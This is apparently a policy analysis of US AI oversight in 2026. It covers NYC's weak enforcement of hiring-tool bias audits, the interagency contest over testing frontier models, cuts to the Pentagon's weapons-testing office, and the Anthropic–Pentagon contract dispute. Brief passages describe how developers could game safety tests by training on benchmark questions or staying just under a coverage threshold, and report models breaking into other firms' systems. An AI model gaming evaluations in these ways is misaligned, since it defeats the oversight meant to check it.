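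An employer with bad audit results has a good reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence in one. The threat of a lawsuit is also supposed to make the audits effective. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the part of civil rights law that covers unintentional discrimination of this kind. The commission is the federal agency that enforces that law. If the attack succeeds, employers will have less to fear from publishing a bad ratio and less reason to improve it.

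### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

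Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Because the violations are only potential, and several may belong to one company, they do not show that half of the companies broke the law. But a ratio of 17 to 1 on the same documents is hard to attribute to differences of opinion. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which could have supplied technical help.

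Because all 32 companies had published something, the department's review could not have detected an employer that used a tool and published nothing. To find those employers, it relied on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's general information and complaint line, which routed three correctly. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

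The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That claim is weak, since the department had mostly looked at employers that were at least trying to comply. It also said that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better tracking of complaints, training for staff, technical advice from the Office of Technology and Innovation, and demonstrations of tools. It did not fully accept the three that would have led it to look for problems itself: finding out why complaints were so rare, searching for violations that nobody had complained about, and investigating all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

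### New leaders and more money in 2026

Within weeks of the audit, Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office and appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Law firms and consultants that sell compliance advice have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which would include this one.

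Other work competes strongly with hiring software for the new staff's time. The new division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers and will support the city's enforcement of wage laws, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. WilmerHale's list of open rulemakings includes hidden fees and AI chatbots but not hiring tools. The New York City Council's latest step on the subject, *Local Law 25* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and adds no duties for private employers.

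### Why enforcement was so weak

Complaints are a cheap way to oversee thousands of firms if the people harmed can tell that something is wrong, but under this law they mostly cannot. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who received no notice will seldom know that the employer used one. So the employers who ignore the law most completely are the least likely to prompt a complaint. An applicant who does find out has little to gain from complaining, since the department can act only on the missing audit or notice and passes claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

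The badly run phone line is a smaller problem than it seems. If 311 lost three-quarters of all complaints, the two that arrived in two years would imply about eight attempts. Twelve test calls are too few to give a reliable rate, but even if the line lost 19 of every 20 complaints, the total would be only about 40. By comparison, the hospital group NYU Langone Health told the department in a comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page for the rule, that it had received 368,536 job applications in a year. Fixing the phone line will help the few people who call, but nearly everyone else never had a reason to call.

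A shortage of technical staff explains even less. The department did not need a data scientist to check whether a summary was on a website or whether an auditor had a stake in the vendor, and the Office of Technology and Innovation was available to help with harder questions. The department may well have lacked ordinary investigators, which would account for its reluctance to search for violations, but not for missing at least 16 potential problems in documents it did review.

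The department's other priorities better explain those reviews. The official goals of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection include enforcing consumer law, helping businesses get licences, and investigating workers' complaints promptly. Checking the statistics in a bias audit has little in common with this work, and Wilson's theory of mission predicts that an agency will give such a task less energy. An official who can recover unpaid wages for delivery workers could reasonably decide that a missing web page matters less. The department's behaviour also counts against Niskanen's original theory, because an agency that wanted the largest possible budget would have read the law broadly and asked for money to enforce it.

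The law relies on employers to decide whether it covers them, which best explains why audits are missing, though not why the checks on existing audits are weak. The Council contributed to this problem by using the vague word "substantially" in the statute. The department's tests then made coverage depend on how much weight an employer gives to a score, which an inspector can learn only by asking. *Null Compliance* concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller's staff held that the department had this power but rarely used it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which supports the Comptroller's reading.

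More inspections would still not affect an employer that gives the software slightly less weight than its other criteria, because that employer is obeying the rule. Levine could change this without the Council's permission, because the department wrote the three tests and can replace them through the same process of drafts and hearings.

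## Which US agency tests frontier models

In 2026, several offices in Washington competed for the power to test frontier models before their developers release them. Congress has not required such tests, and until June the mandate for them consisted of voluntary agreements between AI companies and the Commerce Department. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave most of the leading roles to other agencies. Offices that would carry out the order had argued over what it should contain, so the contest affected the order's text as well as its implementation.

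### A small office with voluntary agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers expected the office to turn from safety to acceleration when Trump returned. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and it continued testing models. Its third and current name is the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

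Gold's CNN article *‘It feels like early COVID’* puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at under $15 million. That funding is a $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan that covers two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. Developers give CAISI access to models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want this version because a model that refuses to help a hacker may still be able to do so, and someone may find a way around the refusal. Other agencies can lend experts through a task force called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic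 spying and protects classified networks, among the original members.

CAISI cannot block a release, and nobody has to act on its findings. Transformer reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents published with their newest models, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have shared its findings privately, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its tests, but better evidence that the public could learn little from them.

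### From the May announcement to the October task force

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. That month the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Chris Fall replaced him.

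On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations and described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. The same day, a White House official insisted that Trump himself would announce any new policy, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

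Within days the announcement had disappeared from NIST's website. The only reported reason comes from unnamed sources, who told Gold that the White House had asked for the deletion because the page would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign. The Next Web reports that CAISI's staff received no explanation. Both accounts could be true if only the office's leaders heard the reason.

Most of what the public knows about the argument inside the administration also comes from unnamed officials. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in the Washington Post, quoted one person who called it a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a small White House office under Sean Cairncross that coordinates cybersecurity policy, had proposed a large evaluation centre under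 the director of national intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials objected.

Trump postponed an executive order on AI security hours before he planned to sign it on 21 May. He said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China. According to multiple sources in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a late draft gave agencies 90 days to study new models with developers' consent and assigned classified evaluations to the NSA. The Next Web describes a draft that gave CAISI a formal mandate. The reporters may have seen different versions, in which case CAISI lost its mandate during the drafting.

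On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack, and use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. The order rules out any licence or compulsory approval. Its only role for Commerce, through NIST, is to be consulted by the other agencies.

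A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal named Cairncross as one of the officials. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", without confirming or denying the instruction. Gold's sources also said the White House had told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

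On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI continue to work alongside it and publish its research where possible. Three weeks later, CAISI published a report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. It is unclear whether the pause had ended, had never covered Chinese models, or had been narrower than the sources described.

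The administration also intervened against particular models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to government-approved partners. The administration later let the companies release all of these models. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company withdrew it, according to Transformer, but the results apparently had little influence compared with the views of Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, other advisers and several business leaders.

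The framework was due on 1 August. According to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, an official told Reuters on 3 August that it was final, but did not explain what the tests would measure or how agencies would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. The administration had shown it to some companies but largely left out developers of open-source models, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. It was still unpublished on 13 October,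 when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and Wiles (AP, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). By 16 October it had started work, with 120 days to deliver its report, and it told AI companies to report incidents. It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

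### What each office stood to gain or lose

*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, shows how much the June order changed which agencies do what. Six months earlier, few observers would have expected the Treasury to have a leading role.

| Office | Role before June | Role under the order | What it stood to gain or lose |
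|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Tested models under agreements with five developers | None by name; NIST is consulted | Its place as the companies' main contact, and perhaps its specialists |
| NSA | Lent experts to CAISI's tests | Co-leads the benchmark and framework; its director decides which models are covered | Early sight of models that can break into networks; blame if it misjudges one |
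| Treasury | Little part in AI policy | Co-leads the benchmark and framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Influence well beyond banking |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinated cybersecurity policy | Consulted at nearly every step | Influence over testing without having to run it |
| CISA | Defended civilian federal networks | Co-leads the benchmark and framework | A prominent new duty, with fewer staff to do it |
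| Director of national intelligence | No part in CAISI's agreements | None | A large new centre, under the spring proposal |

None of the offices stood to gain much money from the order, at least at first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the next fiscal year. This counts against Niskanen's original theory, in which officials seek large budgets, unless the officials here expected money later. It fits Dunleavy's account better, because deciding which models the government should worry about is influential work close to the president.

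The table shows what the offices could gain, not whether they sought it. Reporters attribute the proposal for an intelligence centre to the National Cyber Director's office, but they offer much less evidence that the NSA asked for the job. An intelligence agency might reasonably be wary of it, for the same reason Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement. If a model the NSA had judged harmless later helped criminals shut down a hospital, the agency would face awkward public questions about work it prefers to keep secret.

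### The case for secrecy and the case for civilians

The security argument for the NSA rests mainly on its expertise. It has some of the government's best hackers, and Mythos drew officials' attention to the danger of hacking. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, and that agencies now felt able to take a model and test it themselves. Some tests also require secret knowledge. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that only the government can adequately measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

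Secrecy has advantages in testing. A published list of which models are best at breaking into systems would also help criminals. If developers know the test questions, their models may learn the answers in training, and the scores will be a poor guide to how the models perform in new situations. A developer that knows the exact threshold for a covered model could keep its model just below it.

But these arguments are stronger reasons for classified testing than for taking the lead away from CAISI. CAISI's agreements already allowed testing in classified settings, and NSA experts took part through TRAINS. Secrecy can also create a security risk when it concentrates information. The Congressional Research Service warns that a store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could become a target.

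Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the results as a weapon. People who favoured CAISI told CNN that it was the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. OpenAI publicly argued for a civilian evaluator. Budd added that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to warn American businesses about security flaws.

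Some of these advocates had a stake in the outcome, since Commerce would keep its role and OpenAI would keep a tester that knew the company and had no power to stop it. Their arguments could still be right, as a foreign hospital might well hesitate to buy a model after hearing that the NSA had held it for a month. The Commerce officials' prediction has not obviously come true. The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss the tests in August, and executives signed a voluntary accord on AI development in late September. But these events are weak evidence against the prediction, because the June export controls had given companies a strong reason to cooperate with whoever was in charge.

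CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which may not be neutral about safety testing. Its mission is to promote economic growth, and finding that a successful American product is dangerous would conflict with that, so the department has something close to a dual mandate. The NSA has a different conflict. It breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to use a flaw that a model has found instead of having it fixed.

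Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping the benchmark secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not call for classifying the framework, which sets out how developers take part. A hacker would gain little from learning how many days the government may keep a model or what confidentiality it promises. Officials may have wanted time to adjust the terms with companies before publishing them. But developers who have not seen the rules cannot prepare for them, and outsiders cannot check whether the agencies follow them.

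### How the rule changed

The contest changed who leads the tests, what they measure and who learns the results.

| | CAISI's agreements, 5 May | Draft order, 21 May | Executive Order 14409, 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | NSA, in classified evaluations | Treasury, NSA and CISA develop the benchmark; the NSA director decides which models are covered |
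| What they test | National security risks, such as hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Cybersecurity and national security concerns | Advanced hacking ability |
| When | Before and after release, with no set period announced | Up to 90 days before public release | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" |
| Who sees the results | Government and developers; CAISI published some reports | Officials with clearance | Officials with clearance; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

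The cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks because the periods end at different points. The draft's period ended at public release, while the signed order's ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as banks or utilities that will use it to find their own weaknesses. If the government gets the model 30 days before those partners, and they get it 30 days before the public, agencies will have it 60 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, though, so a developer could offer agencies a single day.

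The narrower subject of the tests may matter more. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was bad at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order. CAISI's published duties still include biological and chemical risks, so someone may test for them, but the order sets no period for developers to submit a model for that purpose. The Journal reported that officials worried about biological weapons as well as hacking, which makes it harder to explain the omission as a reflection of their fears.

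Bargaining among offices may explain the order's focus on hacking. The Treasury worries about banks, the NSA and CISA protect networks, and the National Cyber Director's office reportedly led much of the drafting. All of them deal with hacking. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, belonged to CAISI's task force but has no part in the order. However, the Mythos scare was about hacking, and officials in a hurry might have written the same text whichever agencies took part.

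The public lost less information than the order to CAISI suggests, because it had little to begin with. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI's best-known public reports concerned Chinese models. In July, CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model's hacking ability was similar to that of an Anthropic model released in February. Anybody can download GLM-5.2's weights and run the same kind of test, so publishing this result revealed little. But when an unreleased American model is tested, outsiders may never learn that the test took place.

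Taking part is voluntary, but refusing may have serious consequences. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that the arrangements could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet. If, for example, a 30-day delay would cost a developer $60 million and an export ban like June's would cost it $1 billion, the developer would do better to submit its model if refusing would raise the chance of a ban by more than six percentage points. The order does not threaten a ban, but a company that watched Anthropic withdraw two models could easily imagine one. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

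### Agency self-interest or a president changing course

On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order, and for more than a year his administration treated safety rules as a burden on industry. But after Mythos he accepted government testing of unreleased models. He also seems to have influenced the terms, since the order he signed twelve days after the postponement had a shorter window than the draft he had refused and explicitly banned compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a broader habit of intervening company by company without published standards, which is also consistent with his wanting to keep his options open.

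Trump's change of course on testing does not explain why the work went to new offices, because an existing office already tested models, had signed agreements and had completed more than 40 evaluations. When he postponed the order, he publicly cited its content and competition with China, and did not mention which agency should be in charge. He might have trusted the NSA more than an office founded under Biden, although Lutnick had already rebuilt and renamed that office and the White House had chosen to replace its leader.

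CAISI's lack of capacity explains only part of the new arrangement. Its thirty people could not examine every important model closely, and the NSA has far more specialists. Capacity is a weaker explanation for the choice of the other two lead agencies, CISA and the Treasury. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, and the Brennan Center notes that the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The Treasury was new to the subject. If officials had assigned the work by skill, CAISI would probably have ranked above both. Expanding CAISI would also have been cheap, since its whole budget is tiny by federal standards.

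The order leaves agencies to define a covered model, and this unclear wording explains some of the later confusion. People at AI companies told CNN that they did not know which models the government would review. Unclear wording cannot explain the reported instruction to stop publishing, which was clear.

The remaining explanation is competition between agencies for control of testing, and the evidence for it is suggestive but comes mostly from anonymous sources. The case is difficult because CAISI's instructions came from the White House and so look like orders from above, but Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly gave them, ran an office that had proposed moving the work elsewhere. CAISI did not obviously drift from its mandate. It took down the page, apparently stopped publishing for some weeks, and kept testing.

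Pausing an office's reports while a new policy takes shape can be reasonable, because publishing one set of standards in June and another in August would cause confusion. The reported ban on CAISI attending interagency meetings is much harder to justify that way. CAISI had more experience testing unreleased models than any other participant, and excluding it would make the new benchmark worse. If the ban continued after 2 June, it would also be hard to reconcile with the order's requirement to consult Commerce through NIST, although NIST could have sent someone else.

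Allison and Halperin would expect bargaining to continue after a president's decision, and it did. Officials argued over Anthropic's models within weeks of the signing, and Commerce, which had lost the lead on testing, used its export powers to make the most forceful decision of the summer, though Transformer reports that advisers and other departments pressed it first to restrict the models and then to reopen access. Most likely, Trump settled how long the tests could last and whether they would be compulsory, and his officials fought over who would run them. Better evidence could change this conclusion, because nearly everything known about the fight comes from participants or people who heard about it from them.

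The dispute has done CAISI some harm, whatever caused it. Transformer listed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, among CAISI's staff, but Gold later described him as a former adviser. Representative Ro Khanna has asked Lutnick why the office has no permanent director. Neither fact proves that the dispute drove people away, but specialists who can earn far more at an AI company have little reason to join an office that may not be allowed to publish their work.

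The October task force put part of the work under the director of national intelligence, where the National Cyber Director's office had wanted it in the spring. AP named members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and OPM but none from Commerce or the Treasury, though its list may be incomplete. CAISI has meanwhile resumed a visible role under its new name. It has published advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI, a subject the task force has also taken up. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much AI improves what a person can do. The task force's 120 days end in the first half of that month, so Clayton will probably report before the comment period closes.

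## How the Pentagon tests and buys AI

The NSA, whose director now decides which frontier models the government examines for hacking ability, is part of the Department of Defense. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also uses a lot of AI, and OMB's safeguards for civilian agencies do not cover its national security systems. The main checks on military AI are an independent test office that Congress created and an internal directive on autonomous weapons. Companies that sell AI to the department can also set terms, and in 2026 a dispute over one company's terms reached two federal courts.

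### The office that checks the services' tests

The armed services develop their own weapons and run their own tests, so the officers who judge a weapon often work for the service that wants it. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee this testing. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), legislators worried that the services tested weapons inadequately and that Congress lacked the information it needed. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests.

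An operational test assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat, a harder standard than meeting technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* by the watchdog group POGO. A drone's camera might have the resolution its contract requires and still miss tanks under camouflage netting.

The president nominates and the Senate confirms the director of the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office, according to MeriTalk's *DoD downsizing operational test and evaluation office*. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, outside the services' chain of command. For major programmes, the director approves the plans for operational tests and reports on the results before full production begins. The director cannot stop the Pentagon from buying a weapon, but if the Secretary buys one that the director has called ineffective,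 Congress will know about that finding.

Under the department's directive on autonomous weapons, the director also oversees the standards for testing these weapons realistically and evaluates whether those on the office's oversight list have met them. In late 2024, the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

AI makes this work harder because testers need many trials to find a rare error. Suppose a drone's software has a 1 percent chance of picking the wrong target in each engagement, independent of the others. A test of 20 engagements would reveal no error 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). Testers would need about 300 engagements to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A software update could change the error rate, and then they would have to start again. Simulations can supply many of the trials cheaply, but somebody has to check that the simulated battlefield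 resembles a real one.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. He ended the office's contractor support within a week and put its senior executives on leave. He chose Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties, which put an official from one of the services in charge of the office that oversees them.

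Sources differ on how large the office had been. A defense official gave a total of 94 staff, including 82 civilians, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A letter from members of both armed services committees, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in August 2026, cites GAO for a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts before the order. The counts may treat vacancies or some groups of staff differently. The breakdown also includes a partial recovery that the letter leaves out:

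| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Salaries could account for only a small part of that. Even if the office lost 96 posts, the largest plausible number, and each cost $300,000 a year, the saving would be about $29 million. The rest would have to come from contractors and other spending on oversight.

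The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. By GAO's count of posts, the number of programmes per civilian rose from about three to nearly six in June 2025, then fell to about four as posts returned. These ratios understate the loss of oversight because the office no longer oversees the 92 programmes that left the list. Some may have left for other reasons, since GAO attributes the shorter list to several factors.

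GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff who assess individual weapons said they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were more likely to receive weapons with problems that nobody had documented. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because Hegseth's order had stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit contractor that held the data. The staff's colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their views, but the loss of access is documented.

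Congress objected to the cuts but did not reverse them. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The legislators' August letter asked Hegseth to restore them, because the office's main power is to publish its findings.

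Former senior defence officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that shrinking the test office could get weapons to troops faster, though at the risk of losing independent oversight. Delays can also lead to deaths, if soldiers go without a working defence against drones while testers finish a report. The case for the cut would be stronger if the department had published the review behind the order. The legislators wrote that the department had given them no analysis to justify the decision.

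### The faster buying route

Hegseth told the office to keep only its statutory functions, which do not cover every kind of programme. The department can buy weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, meant for prototypes and equipment that it can field within about five years. The office can choose to oversee programmes on this route, but its formal mandate does not include them. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110.

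Some of the office's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, in effect reclassifying their weapons. GAO did not report that any service had done so. AI-enabled weapons would be obvious candidates, since their software changes quickly and their makers want fast decisions. GAO suggested that Congress consider writing these programmes into the law.

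Involving testers earlier could reduce the conflict between speed and safety. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including bringing testers into a programme's planning early and testing repeatedly with digital models of the weapon. According to GAO, the department agreed fully with seven, partly with five and not at all with one. The legislators claim in their letter that the department had acted on none of them by August. Agreeing to a recommendation takes little effort, so the lack of action is better evidence of the department's priorities than its replies are.

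### The directive on autonomous weapons

The department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The department must design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard does not require a person to approve each shot.

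Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the Pentagon fields them. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether the weapon has performed reliably in realistic tests and whether operators can understand and control it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

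Some weapons are exempt from the review, including semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend ships or bases from incoming missiles. A drone that flies to a particular tank chosen by its operator is semi-autonomous. The drone becomes autonomous if new software lets it choose any tank it finds in an area. A service that describes the operator's role generously could therefore keep a weapon out of the review.

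The department does not routinely announce which weapons have passed the directive's review or received a waiver, so outsiders cannot tell whether waivers are rare, or whether services avoid the review by calling their weapons semi-autonomous. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress required periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so members of the defence committees may know more.

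The directive seems to have remained in force in 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the department should update its definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Hegseth could rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though he would have to notify the defence committees.

The defence secretary's AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026, favours fewer restrictions. Its passage on responsible AI calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The strategy also instructs officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. This provision prevents vendors from limiting how the department uses their AI, whereas civilian agencies were adding terms that constrained vendors.

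### Anthropic's contract terms

The clause conflicted with a contract the department already had. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the department used the model.

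No law, executive order or directive required the department to accept these terms. They were a supplier's conditions of sale, so the department could reject them without departing from a mandate and buy from another supplier.

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

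Both sides had a reasonable point about who should decide. A commander cannot rely on a tool whose maker may object to a mission, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, added that a vendor's power to withhold a technology or set conditions on its use can create an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. But the word "lawful" gives a supplier little assurance, because the department can rewrite or waive its own rules on autonomous weapons. A company that wants a lasting limit has to write it into the contract or persuade Congress to make it law.

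At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

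In 2010 Congress created the power to designate supply chain risks, to protect military systems from sabotage. The statute defines the risk as an "adversary" subverting a system to spy on it or disrupt it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, justified designating Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during operations, had sought a role in approving military decisions, and had become hostile in the press. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

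### Two courts, two rulings

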